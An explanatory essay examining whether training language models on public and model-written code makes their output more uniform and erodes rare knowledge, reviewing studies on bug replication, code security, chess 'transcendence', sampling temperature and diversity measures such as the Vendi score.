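# Does training language models on public code make their output more uniform and erode rare knowledge?

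## The argument and the terms it needs

Large language models are programs that write text piece by piece by predicting what is likely to come next. They learned to program mostly from public code, which is source code that anyone can read online. Most of it is stored in repositories (project folders with their change history) on sites such as GitHub. Programmers now write software with these models and publish much of it on the same sites, so the next model can learn from the last one's programs. Critics fear that models learn the common way of doing things, people publish the resulting code, and the common way then appears even more often in later models' training data, so that unusual knowledge is gradually lost.

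In that form the argument is hard to test, because it packs together five claims that could each be true or false:

1. A model that learns from mostly mediocre code gives mediocre answers.
2. Its answers vary less than the human work it learned from.
3. Those answers enter the public record, and from there the collections that later models learn from.
4. Retraining on them makes the next model narrower.
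5. Rare knowledge disappears, so models answer unusual and new questions worse.

Claims 1 and 2 concern a single model and would matter even if nobody published its output. Claim 2 is known in the literature as "generative monoculture", a term *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) uses for output that is much less diverse than the training data available for the same task. Claim 4 depends on claim 3. Claim 5 does not depend on claim 4, because if people ask a model and stop writing up what they find out, later models will lack that knowledge however carefully developers retrain them. The claims are easy to confuse. For instance, showing that today's models give similar answers does not establish that tomorrow's will be worse.

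Claim 3 covers more than pasted code. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, describe the direct route, in which a model writes code that goes into GitHub and then into the next training corpus (the text and code from which a model learns). *RAG Collapse* (2026) adds an indirect route, in which a writer asks ChatGPT for the best films ever made and then writes the article unaided. No detector of machine text would flag the article, because a person wrote every sentence, even though the model chose the films. A programmer who asks a model which library to use and then types the code by hand does much the same. AI developers also keep collecting new web pages. Anthropic (2026), in its summary of the training content for Claude Opus 5, gives the collection period as March 2024 to July 2026.

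### Which stages of training copy existing code

*2025 LLM Year in Review* (Karpathy, 2025) lists the sequence of training stages that labs had settled on by the start of 2025: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning from human feedback. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards became another major stage that year. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning train the model to imitate existing text, which the reinforcement learning stages do not do directly.

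For pretraining, software cuts the corpus into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives a stretch of tokens and assigns a probability to every possible next one. Training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, by minimising the average of −log *p*, where *p* is that probability. If half the programs in some situation continue one way and half another, the lowest average comes from giving each continuation a probability of one half. Giving one of them nearly all the probability makes −log *p* large whenever the other occurs. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards the frequencies in the corpus, including those of rare continuations, though real models only approximate them. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) states as a theorem that a learner flexible enough to represent these frequencies recovers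 them.

The training corpora are very large. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained four of its six models on 22 trillion tokens (*K2-Horizon*, 2026). To make a model that specialises in programming, the Qwen Team continued next-token training on GitHub code in 370 programming languages. About 600 billion tokens of that code were whole repositories, so that the model could learn how a project's files depend on each other (*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report*, 2026).

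Models write some of this text. The K2 Team made about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data (training data that a model produces) for pretraining, and Anthropic lists synthetic data from other models in the training data for Claude Fable 5. These developers added synthetic data on purpose, while Claim 3 is about machine-written code that gets into a corpus because nobody filtered it out.

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on the same next-token objective, but with prompts paired with responses. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains that this teaches the model to follow instructions. The model still learns by copying, but from examples that somebody selected.

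In preference tuning, a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like the chosen one more likely. Developers can train directly on such pairs, or they can first train a second model to predict people's choices and use it to score new answers. The Qwen Team uses a judging model to compare answers from the team's own strongest models against a checklist that includes factual accuracy, usefulness and conversational style, and then fine-tunes on the ranked results. In that step, the new model learns to copy earlier models' answers that the judging model ranked highly, and no new public code is added. Preference tuning often acts as sharpening, which is any step that makes likely answers even more likely.

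In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries tasks and an automatic check decides whether it succeeded. *ReSyn* (2026) sets out the loop:

- The procedure draws a question, and the model writes several candidate solutions.
- A verifier returns 1 for each correct solution and 0 for each wrong one.
- An update makes the correct solutions likelier and the wrong ones less likely.

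For code, the verifier is usually a set of tests that run the program. A program unlike what people usually write gets the same basic reward as a conventional one if both pass.

Public code still enters this stage, because it supplies many of the tasks. The Qwen Team takes pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from GitHub and splits each into the faulty program, the fix and the accompanying tests. For another set of tasks, the team's own models write the tests, and the team keeps those on which independently generated solutions agree most. This stage can reward only solutions that the model has produced, so a method to which the model gives almost no probability may never be rewarded.

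### The long tail

Claim 5 is about the long tail, which means the many items (languages, libraries, facts, methods) that each appear rarely in a corpus. Suppose a corpus contains one million programs that read dates, and each uses one library (a package of ready-made code). The names and numbers in this example are invented.

| Library | Programs that use it | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alder | 500,000 | 50% |
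| Birch | 250,000 | 25% |
| Cedar | 50,000 | 5% |
| 4,000 others, with 50 programs each | 200,000 | 20% |

The last row shows the tail, 4,000 libraries that each have a share of 0.005%. Together they account for a fifth of all the programs, four times as many as Cedar, but a benchmark of a hundred ordinary date problems would most likely not involve any particular one of them. Some exist because they do something Alder cannot, such as handling an obsolete calendar. A model could lose a hundred of these libraries with very little change in its usual scores.

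### Temperature

A trained model outputs probabilities, which software uses to choose an answer. A higher temperature setting makes the choices more varied, and a lower one keeps them closer to the most likely answer. At temperature *T*, the software raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose a model has learned the shares in the table perfectly and chooses a library in a single draw, although in reality a name can take several tokens. At temperature 1, it recommends Alder half the time and a library from the tail one time in five, just as in the corpus. At temperature 0.5, the software squares every share and rescales the results to total 100%. Alder rises to 79%, Birch falls to 20%, Cedar drops below 1%, and the whole tail shrinks to about 0.003%, or one answer in 31,500. As the temperature approaches zero, Alder's share approaches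 100%. Temperatures above 1 distort the shares in the opposite direction. At temperature 2, the tail gets 95% of the answers.

The model is identical in all these cases. A rare library that never appears in ordinary answers may still be represented in the model, and a question that mentions the obsolete calendar may bring it out. But if people publish the answers from temperature 0.5 and a developer trains the next model only on those, the new model learns from a corpus whose tail has shrunk to almost nothing. Recursive training, which means training on the output of earlier models over several rounds, can in this way turn a narrow range of answers into a loss of knowledge. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that vendors have moved away from letting users control sampling, so programmers cannot always raise the temperature themselves.

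### Three readings of "the average answer"

People often phrase claim 1 as "a model gives the average of public code." "Average" can mean the mean, the most frequent answer or the answer of a typical author, and these can be very different.

Suppose 100 programmers decide how many seconds a program should wait for a server before it gives up. Forty write 30, twenty write 5, twenty write 10 and twenty write 300. The mean is 75, which nobody wrote. (Whole programs have no mean, although one can average their lengths or bug counts.) The most frequent answer is 30. A typical author, meaning one picked at random, probably wrote something other than 30, because sixty of the hundred did.

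Suppose 30 is the right value. A model that always gives the most frequent answer is then always right, even though most of the people it learned from were wrong, because their mistakes differ and no single mistake is as common as the correct answer. But if the forty all copied a bad value from the same tutorial, the model is always wrong, and the better programmers among the other sixty make no difference. Whether mediocre code leads to mediocre answers therefore depends a lot on whether programmers make the same errors.

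Which reading comes closest depends on the temperature. At temperature 1 an ideal model behaves like an author picked at random, and at low temperature it moves towards the most frequent answer. The programmer Dhadge (2026) describes the most frequent answer in *The AI Feedback Loop* when he writes that models often default to React, a popular toolkit for building web pages, because they were trained on the most examples of it. His complaint is about the lack of variety, and the React code itself may be perfectly good.

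### Who presses the argument and who doubts it

Researchers who study model collapse, in which recursive training makes models lose rare content and later quality, argue most strongly for claims 4 and 5. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, want developers to preserve access to human data and keep collecting more of it. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) extends the concern to the variety of human languages. Economists, including Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, focus on human behavior and model people putting in less of the effort that adds to shared knowledge.

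Working programmers tend to start from what they see in their own projects. *The AI Code Feedback Loop*, an article for developers, predicts that rarely used programming interfaces and the idioms of specialised fields will fade first, while scores on common tasks may even improve. *AI Is a Mirror of Our Engineering Culture* puts more weight on claim 1, arguing that public code was already flawed and that generated code now joins it in the next training corpus.

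In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) criticize many collapse experiments for replacing the old data in each round with the latest model's output. They argue that new text on the real internet accumulates alongside the old. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that the literature uses eight definitions of collapse, some of which conflict, so two teams can look at the same curve and disagree about whether the model collapsed.

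Developers who train models against tests have a different reason for doubt, which is that they can run the code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, notes that flattery can sway a learned judge but not a program that checks whether tests pass. The makers of the code editor Cursor built their model on the same idea. Their *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining followed by large-scale reinforcement learning on realistic programming problems. A test can also serve as a gate, a check that decides which outputs enter the next round of training.

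In *AI se učí z vlastních výstupů. Čeká nás spirála degradace?*, an article in a Czech programmers' magazine, Pavelka (2026) accepts both replies but limits the second. If the same model writes a function and its tests, he argues, both will reflect the same misreading of the task, and the tests will show only that the two are consistent. Song and colleagues have a similar concern about code review, which models increasingly perform.

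The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. The Qwen Team, which relies heavily on tests, still keeps human-made data dominant in the middle phase of training because, it says, too much synthetic data can make responses less diverse. Schaeffer and colleagues reject most of the catastrophic forecasts but write that "there are very real threats to tails of the data distribution". Part of the remaining disagreement is about what to measure. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided when the error on test data stays bounded from round to round. That error is averaged over all the test data, so many of the 4,000 rare date libraries could disappear without changing it much.

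## What a model learns from mediocre examples

Claim 1 is that a model trained on mostly mediocre code gives mediocre answers. The main evidence for it is a series of code models that repeated the faults of public code. The best evidence against it is a chess model that learned only from weak players' games but played better than any of them. Both kinds of model learned by predicting the next token. Much of the difference in their results seems to depend on whether the people in the data made the same mistakes as each other.

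### Code models that repeat faults

In 2021 OpenAI built Codex, an early code model, by further training a general language model on public Python files from GitHub. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested whether faulty code in the prompt made Codex's own code worse. They wrote solutions to 30 short problems, each with a subtle bug, such as a loop that stops one item too early or a single mistyped character. Code like this often runs without an error message but returns a wrong answer. They then gave Codex 158 problems with automatic tests, each preceded by three correct solutions to other problems, three subtly buggy ones, or none.

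Codex did worse after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling it to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Chen and colleagues conclude that Codex could write better code than it did, since correct examples were enough to elicit it. They thought it unlikely that the model did worse only because the buggy prompts were unusual, since GitHub has plenty of code with such bugs.

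The effect of size makes sense given the training objective. Careless functions probably tend to appear near other careless functions, so a model can predict the next function better by using the quality of the last one. Larger models predict better, so they should do this more. Codex's output was therefore closer to the average of code that resembled the prompt than to the average of GitHub.

Coding agents, which are models that can search a repository, edit files and run programs, still behaved this way in 2026. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed the code at 20 places where real C and C++ projects had once contained a known memory-safety flaw (a mistake that lets a program read or write memory it should not touch). Each project had similar code elsewhere, so they prepared two versions of it, one with that similar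 code made more secure and one with it made less secure. They then asked agents to write the missing code, giving them the same task in both versions. An answer counted as secure if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the old flaw no longer did so.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave secure answers 91% of the time in the more secure version and 42% in the less secure one. Across five models, the average drop was 35.4 percentage points. When the researchers asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had just written, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so lack of knowledge cannot explain most of the failures. The effect was much smaller when the agents didn't need the existing code. In 96 tasks, they had to build a new web application alongside unrelated finished ones. Compared with having no other applications present, insecure ones lowered the share of answers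 that were both correct and secure by 3.4 points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4.

Both experiments changed the model's context but not its training corpus. They show that models imitate the quality of nearby code, but not that a worse corpus makes a worse model. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) describes a more direct way for bugs in the corpus to reach a model's output. Revision histories keep the buggy version of a function alongside the fix, and a model may learn the buggy one. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-3.5 reproduced the original bug when completing code that had a history of bugs.

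### How often the faults appear

The best-known measurement is *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, 2021), which tested GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant built on the Codex models. The researchers wrote 54 incomplete programs covering 18 kinds of security weakness and asked Copilot to complete each one in up to 25 ways. Of the 1,084 valid programs it produced, 477 (44%) had the weakness being tested. The share was 50% in C and 38% in Python. Further experiments, on prompt wording and on a hardware design language, brought the total to 1,689 programs, about 40% of which were vulnerable.

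Some weaknesses turned up almost every time. A C program can allocate memory by calling malloc, which returns a null pointer if it fails, so the program should check the pointer before using it. In the three scenarios about this check, 58 of the 66 programs were vulnerable.

Newer models still fail such tests often. In February 2025, *BaxBench* (2025) tested 11 models on 392 tasks that involved writing the server side of a web application, and even the flagship models rarely wrote one that was both correct and secure. Veracode, a company that sells code scanning, asks models to complete functions that can be written either securely or insecurely, and scans the results. In its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), 55% of the answers were secure. *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy* (Vonk, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the average over 18 models was 62%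 and the best score was 73%.

Success rates varied widely by type of flaw. Models avoided weak cryptography in 87% of the October tasks. They avoided SQL injection, in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command, in 84%. They avoided cross-site scripting, in which a user's text can run as a program in another visitor's browser, in only 18%. According to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, models in Veracode's summer report passed 63% of the Python tasks and 30% of the Java tasks. Model size made little difference, with large models passing 53% and small ones 51%.

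These percentages depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Pearce and colleagues designed their scenarios so that a naive answer could be vulnerable, so 40% is a poor estimate for everyday programming. The same weakness can also look common in one test and rare in another. In the Copilot study, 58% of the programs in the SQL injection scenarios were vulnerable, compared with 19% in the cross-site scripting scenarios. Veracode found the opposite ranking. Models may have changed in five years, but the tasks and the rules for counting a flaw also differed.

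Judging whether models write worse code than the people they learned from also requires a rate for human code. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) searched GitHub for comments in which programmers credited an AI tool, and compared that code with code of similar length written in the same project before its first sign of AI use. GitHub's security scanner, CodeQL, raised 10.04 alerts per thousand lines of the likely AI code and 13.56 per thousand lines of the human code. Around half of the alerts in both groups concerned unused or ineffective code, so the totals are a weak measure of danger. High-risk alerts were almost equally common, at 0.514 per thousand lines of AI code and 0.52 per thousand lines of human code. AI code had more of them in C, C#, JavaScript and Ruby, and fewer in C++, Java and Python.

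Programmers had selected and often edited this code before they published it, so raw model output could be worse. Still, the published AI code was about as risky as the human code around it, which is consistent with models mostly reproducing typical practice.

### A chess model that beat its teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, asked whether a model that only imitates people can outperform everyone it imitates. They chose chess because its rating systems measure skill well. They drew on about a billion games that people had played on the site Lichess, and trained three models only on games between players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models learned to predict the next character in a written record of each game. They never received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

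The researchers then rated the models at several temperatures by playing them against Stockfish, a chess program. At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always picks the likeliest continuation, the first two models reached a rating of about 1500, surpassing every player in their training data, the first by about 500 points. The third model, which had learned from the better players, did not surpass its own limit of 1500.

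Low temperature is essential to this result. Suppose a model has learned the players' choices perfectly and draws from them at temperature 1. In any position, its probability for a move is then the average of the probabilities with which the individual players would choose it. Its expected score is the average of their expected scores, and an average cannot be higher than the highest number in it. So at temperature 1 an ideal imitator can at best equal the best player. (The proof assumes that every player is equally likely to supply the move in any given position.)

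At a temperature near zero, the model plays the move that the players together give the most probability. This amounts to a plurality vote, in which the winner needs more votes than any rival but not a majority. Zhang and colleagues prove that the model beats the best player at a low enough temperature if and only if always choosing the winner of this vote would beat the best player.

A vote can do this because most of a weak player's moves are reasonable, and when one player blunders, most of the others would have played something else. Zhang and colleagues checked where the improvement came from by having Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each move. Compared with temperature 1, the lowest temperature raised that chance by only 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Much of the gain came from avoiding blunders at a few critical moments.

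Programs can work in the same way. Suppose a program requires ten separate decisions, 80% of authors get each one right, and their errors are independent. Then about 11% of authors (0.8¹⁰) write a program with no errors. A model that follows the majority on each decision gets all ten right, even though about 89% of the programs it learned from contain a mistake.

The third chess model shows the limits of this. Zhang and colleagues measured how much players' moves varied in positions that occurred in many games, and found less variety in the data with stronger players. Their hypothesized explanation is that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random errors. The stronger players presumably share some gaps in knowledge, which a vote among them cannot fill. Zhang and colleagues say that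 their result shows the removal of errors and gives no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

### Scattered mistakes and shared mistakes

The timeout example showed that the most frequent answer can be right when most authors are wrong. Whether it is right depends on how the mistakes are spread. Suppose 40% of authors write a function correctly and the other 60% split evenly over six different mistakes. Each mistake then has a 10% share, so the correct version is four times as common as any of them. If the 60% all make the same mistake instead, the most frequent version is wrong, even though 40% of authors still write the function correctly.

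At temperature *T*, the share of right answers is 0.4^(1/*T*) / (0.4^(1/*T*) + 6 × 0.1^(1/*T*)) with six mistakes, and 0.4^(1/*T*) / (0.4^(1/*T*) + 0.6^(1/*T*)) with one shared mistake.

| Temperature | Right answers with six different mistakes | Right answers with one shared mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 16% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the first model nearly perfect and the second useless. If six mistakes are equally common, the right version is the most frequent once its share exceeds one seventh, so even a corpus in which 85% of authors are wrong could in principle produce a model that is always right. But the lead would be so narrow that a small error in what the model learned would be enough to reverse the result.

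A model can also favor a wrong answer because the right one can be written in several ways. Suppose 60% of authors include a safety check, split evenly among four forms at 15% each, and 40% leave it out. The most common single version then has no check, even though most authors included one. Real models generate one token at a time, so the probabilities of forms that begin with the same token add up at that token, which reduces the problem.

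The two studies of early code models are consistent with this distinction. A later version of Codex solved 37.7% of a set of short programming problems with one attempt at each. When Chen and colleagues drew 100 attempts per problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token, it solved 44.5%. Favouring likely answers therefore helped with ordinary correctness, but it apparently didn't help with security in the Copilot study. Copilot's top-ranked suggestion was vulnerable in 24 of the 54 scenarios, or 44%, the same as the share of vulnerable programs among all its suggestions.

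One reason may be that programmers hear from users about ordinary bugs, such as wrong totals, but not about missing safety checks. A program that never checks the pointer from malloc almost always works, so nobody has cause to fix it. Thousands of programmers can also leave out the same check, whereas there are many ways to get a total wrong. This is conjecture, since neither study counted the mistakes in the training corpus.

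Claim 1 is therefore too simple. Mediocre data gives a mediocre model when authors share their mistakes, or when the temperature is high enough that the model often picks something other than the most frequent answer. A prompt full of poor code can have a similar effect, because the model then imitates authors who write that way. If authors make different mistakes and the temperature is low, the model can be better than nearly all the authors it learned from. Low temperature also makes its answers less varied, which is the subject of claim 2.

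### Filtering the code

Developers can filter the corpus before training. For Codex, OpenAI collected 179 gigabytes of unique Python files from 54 million GitHub repositories. It removed files that a program had probably generated, files with very long lines and files with a low proportion of letters and digits, which left 159 gigabytes. These filters take little compute, even on millions of files, but none of them runs the code or looks for bugs, so a neatly formatted function with a wrong formula passes them all.

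A filter that detects mistakes can be useful even if it misses some. In the example with one shared mistake, 60 of every 100 programs are wrong and 40 are right. If a filter removes half of the wrong programs and none of the right ones, 30 wrong programs and 40 right ones remain, so the most frequent version is correct. Removing more than a third of the wrong programs is enough to achieve this. At temperature 1 the gain is smaller, from 40% right answers to 57%.

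Chen and colleagues suggested removing buggy and insecure code from the training data, or labelling each training file by quality and asking the model for high-quality code when using it. Labelling is better for preserving rare knowledge, because it keeps badly written programs in the corpus, and some of them may be among the few that use a rare library. Both methods need a way to judge the code. Chen and colleagues thought developers might have to use automatic analysis to find good examples, since most people find it very hard to write code without bugs.

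They also tried a form of selection, training Codex further on standalone functions that were correctly implemented. The resulting model, Codex-S, which is the later version mentioned above, solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt, up from 28.8%. Some of the gain may have come from familiarity with the format rather than from correctness, since the test problems also asked for standalone functions.

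### Rewarding code that passes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model to write code that passes a check, rather than the code authors typically write. In the example with one shared mistake, if the tests catch the mistake, only the 40% of attempts that are right earn a reward, so training favors the correct answer even though most authors were wrong.

The right version can start out much rarer than 40%. If a model writes it once in 100 attempts on average, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 63%. If it writes it once in 10,000, the chance is only 1%, and training will usually have nothing to reward. A model's less likely answers can include a lot of correct code. Chen and colleagues drew 100 attempts per problem from Codex-S, which solved 77.5% of the problems when they used the tests to choose among the attempts and 44.5% when they chose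 from the same attempts by probability.

However, models are rewarded only for what the tests check, so insecure habits learned from public code can survive where the tests don't cover them. *SecureForge* (2026) asked models for secure code and named the weaknesses it would check for. An automatic scan still found weaknesses in 23% of the outputs, and 12.7% of all outputs were vulnerable but passed their unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the expected results.

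Recent models have also improved much more at writing working code than at writing secure code. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports on a study funded by the security company Checkmarx that tested four models on 200 tasks. The models wrote working code for 83% to 95% of the tasks, up from 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw that the task was designed to elicit. One would expect this pattern if developers rewarded models much more for working code than for secure code, but the study cannot establish the cause because it compared finished models and did not vary their training.

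Developers could extend the rewards to security. Sun and colleagues ran a known attack against each answer, and developers could reward answers that survive the same kind of attack. They would need attacks written for many tasks, and the model would learn to avoid only the flaws those attacks can find.

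## How varied model-written programs are beside human ones

Claim 2 is that a model's programs vary less than the human programs it learned from. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) named this narrowing "generative monoculture" in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*. They tested for it on 100 easy problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. For each problem, they took 20 correct human solutions in Python and had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet, two leading models at the time, write at least 20 correct ones. The models' developers don't disclose their training data, so Wu and colleagues assumed it included these widely available human solutions.

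The models' solutions were far more alike than the human ones. A plagiarism detector found no overlap among the human solutions to any of the problems but gave the models' solutions very high similarity scores. The models also used a narrower range of algorithms (step-by-step methods for solving a problem). But their programs were correct more than twice as often as the human ones, ran faster and used less memory. The accuracy figure probably overstates the models' advantage, because contest records include people's failed early attempts.

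### A larger test

Jangra and Muresan (2026), in *DivAlgo*, made the comparison on a much larger scale. They started from 11,690 contest problems and kept only C++ solutions, so a preference for popular languages cannot affect the result. They dropped duplicates and problems with fewer than 20 correct solutions, which left 9,193 problems with an average of 176 correct solutions each.

They then looked for two human solutions to each problem that used different algorithms. Comparing every pair with a large model would have taken too much computation, so they first used two less demanding measures to find dissimilar solutions. One measure compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to programs so that similar programs get similar lists. The other compares how the parts of each program depend on one another. Language models then judged whether the least similar pairs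 used different algorithms. In one pair, the first program simulates a process one step at a time, and the second uses a table of precomputed jumps to skip ahead.

This process left 7,623 problems, and 1,000 of them became the test set. Each test problem has about 26 human solutions. Jangra and Muresan had 24 models write 50 programs for each problem, using the same short prompt and a temperature of 0.8. They threw out programs that failed the tests and measured the variety of the rest.

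### The Vendi score

For this they used a score that Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted from ecology, where researchers describe a habitat by its "effective number" of species. The calculation starts with a table of the similarity between each pair of programs, from 0 for completely different to 1 for identical. After the table is divided by the number of programs, *n*, its eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, are never negative and add up to 1. They show roughly how the programs divide into groups. The Vendi score is exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ), leaving out any eigenvalue that is zero.

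| Four programs | Eigenvalues | Vendi score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All identical | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| Three identical, one wholly unlike them | ¾, ¼, 0, 0 | 1.75 |
| Two identical pairs, wholly unlike each other | ½, ½, 0, 0 | 2 |
| All wholly unlike | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | 4 |

A set of *n* identical programs scores 1, and a set of *n* wholly unlike ones scores *n*. Real programs fall in between, and their score depends on how similarity is measured. Jangra and Muresan trained an embedding model to imitate language models' judgements of whether two programs use different algorithms. They checked it on a small set of program pairs that other researchers had written by hand. It gave an average similarity of 0.65 to pairs that work differently and 0.87, where the ideal is 1, to pairs that work the same way but look different. At a similarity of 0.87 between each pair, 26 programs that all used one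 algorithm would score about 2.2. The scores are therefore not counts of algorithms, since they also partly reflect how people and models write their code.

The Vendi score is also a poor measure of rare programs. If 99 of 100 programs are identical and one is completely different, the score is 1.06, and replacing the different one with another copy lowers it only to 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) introduces versions that give rare items more weight, but Jangra and Muresan used the standard one, so their results are mainly evidence about fairly common methods.

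### What the models wrote

The human pools scored 14.27 on average. The most varied model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored 4.84, even though it had about 43 correct programs per problem, compared with 27 for the humans. With pools of equal size, the model scored 4.18 and the humans 13.29, so the model's variety score was 31% of the human score.

Jangra and Muresan then tried to get more variety from three models that anyone can download. The table shows the results for the strongest of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, with pools of equal size. The human scores differ slightly because the model solved a slightly different set of problems each time.

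| How they asked | Programs that were correct | Model's score | Human score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature 0.2 | 76.9% | 3.42 | 13.18 |
| Temperature 0.8 | 76.8% | 4.14 | 13.15 |
| Temperature 1.2 | 76.4% | 4.58 | 13.16 |
| Five solutions in one reply | 73.0% | 7.45 | 13.01 |
| Repeated requests for a different algorithm | 74.2% | 8.83 | 13.31 |

Raising the temperature did little. Showing the model its earlier solutions and asking for a fundamentally different algorithm, up to four times in a row, worked best. With this method, the model reached 70.5% of the human score on the 412 problems for which both it and the humans had at least 25 correct solutions. This method worked less well on a weaker model, Microsoft's Phi-4, whose score rose only from 3.22 to 4.16 while its share of correct programs fell from 31% to 24%.

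Using more models helped less than asking one model for different algorithms. When Jangra and Muresan pooled the ordinary answers of all 24 models and drew equal-sized samples, the score was 6.69. Pooling should have added more if each model had a different most common method. The models tended to share the same one, and it was usually the most common among humans too. The more human solutions resembled one of the two reference programs, the more model solutions did, with an average correlation of 0.695. A model that reproduced human frequencies perfectly would also show this correlation, so it is not evidence of narrowing on its own. The models' low Vendi scores are the evidence that they overuse popular methods.

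Jangra and Muresan also tested whether the models could use the less usual method when told to. They took 484 problems with clearly different reference solutions, identified each model's default approach, and then named one of the two approaches in the prompt. Naming the default raised the share of programs that matched it from 91.5% to 93.8%. Naming the other approach raised its share from 15.4% to 34.7%. The models could therefore use some methods that they rarely used unprompted, but when the prompt named the less usual approach, about two thirds of the programs still did not match it.

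This could mean that the models were unable to use those methods, or that the instructions were too vague. The prompts named broad categories such as "dynamic programming", which covers many algorithms. Models follow more specific instructions well, at least on textbook tasks. In *The Invisible Lottery*, Narula, Rafique and Bindschaedler (2026) asked three commercial models for a particular algorithm by name. Of the 120 programs, 118 used it and all passed their tests.

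### One model against a crowd

For each problem, DivAlgo compares solutions by many people with 50 programs from a single model. One programmer asked to solve the same problem 50 times would probably repeat a few methods too, so DivAlgo does not show that a model is less inventive than a person. It is more informative about public code, because if 26 people ask the same model instead of writing their own programs, 26 answers from that model replace 26 human programs.

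But those 26 people would not all type the same prompt, and small differences in wording can change which algorithm a model picks. Narula and colleagues ran 46,535 experiments that kept the task the same but changed the text around it, for example by telling the model to act as a professor or mentioning that the code was for a prototype. For five commercial models, switching between such cues moved some algorithm's share of the answers by a median of 40 percentage points. Irrelevant details such as team names and colour themes moved it by an average of 26 points, though they had no effect in at least half of the cases. Each setting had only five runs, so some of these shifts are due to chance.

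Programmers who use a model in different projects therefore probably get more varied code than DivAlgo's single prompt produced. But extra context can also reduce variety. In one of Narula and colleagues' tasks, the most common method made up 35% of answers to the bare prompt and between 68% and 84% when the prompt included an irrelevant identifier.

Jangra and Muresan kept only problems for which they could find two different human solutions, which favours the humans. But they kept 83% of the eligible problems, so this can hardly explain a threefold gap. The choice of human solutions is a bigger concern. They do not explain how they reduced an average of 176 correct solutions per problem to a pool of about 26. In an earlier step, they had selected up to 21 solutions per problem, mostly because these differed greatly from one another. If the pools include many of those, the human scores are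 too high.

The models tested are also weaker than those many programmers use. Twenty-two of the 24 are open models, several of them small or years old, and the other two are from Google's cheaper Flash line. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models served only as judges. Model size seems to make little difference to default variety. Gemma 4 31B scored 4.14 and a much smaller Gemma scored 4.23, though on a different set of problems. But iterative prompting raised the larger model's score to 8.83 and the smaller one's to only 6.18, so the strongest current models may come closer to human variety when a user asks for it.

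### Why the output is narrow

The narrowing in these experiments does not require retraining on machine-written code. Pretraining pushes a model towards the frequencies in its corpus, so the cause probably lies mainly in what happens afterwards. Sampling explains a little of the narrowing, because Jangra and Muresan used a temperature below 1 and cut off the least likely tokens, both of which make common answers more common. But even at temperature 1.2, Gemma's score was about a third of the human score.

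Preference tuning probably explains more of the uniformity. Wu and colleagues had three versions of Llama 2 write reviews of 742 books, and used a classifier to rate each review as positive or negative. Human reviewers gave almost entirely positive reviews to 2.8% of the books. The figure was 5.9% for the version with only pretraining, 44.7% for one with supervised fine-tuning and 82.1% for one tuned to human preferences. The two tuned versions also learned from different examples, which may account for some of the difference between them. Wu and colleagues did not repeat this comparison with code, where people's preferences may have a different effect.

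Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pass@k*, used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to train three small open models on programming problems, rewarding each program that passed its tests. They used JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores changes such as renamed variables, to compare the variety of the models' programs before and after training. Success on a single attempt rose by 9.5 percentage points on average, but variety fell in 57% of 2,745 comparisons and rose in 36%. The average fall was modest, at 0.046 on a scale from 0 to 1. By the Vendi score, another measure of variety, variety fell in 65% of comparisons.

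Rewarding all correct programs equally can still make a model favour one method. Suppose a model uses method A in 60% of its attempts and method B in 10%, both always correct, and the remaining 30% are wrong. Training then includes six correct A programs for every correct B program. In a simplified version of the update, each round changes the logarithm of each option's weight by its current share times the difference between its reward and the average reward. After five rounds, A has risen to 82%, wrong programs have fallen to 10%, and B, though always correct, has fallen to 8%.

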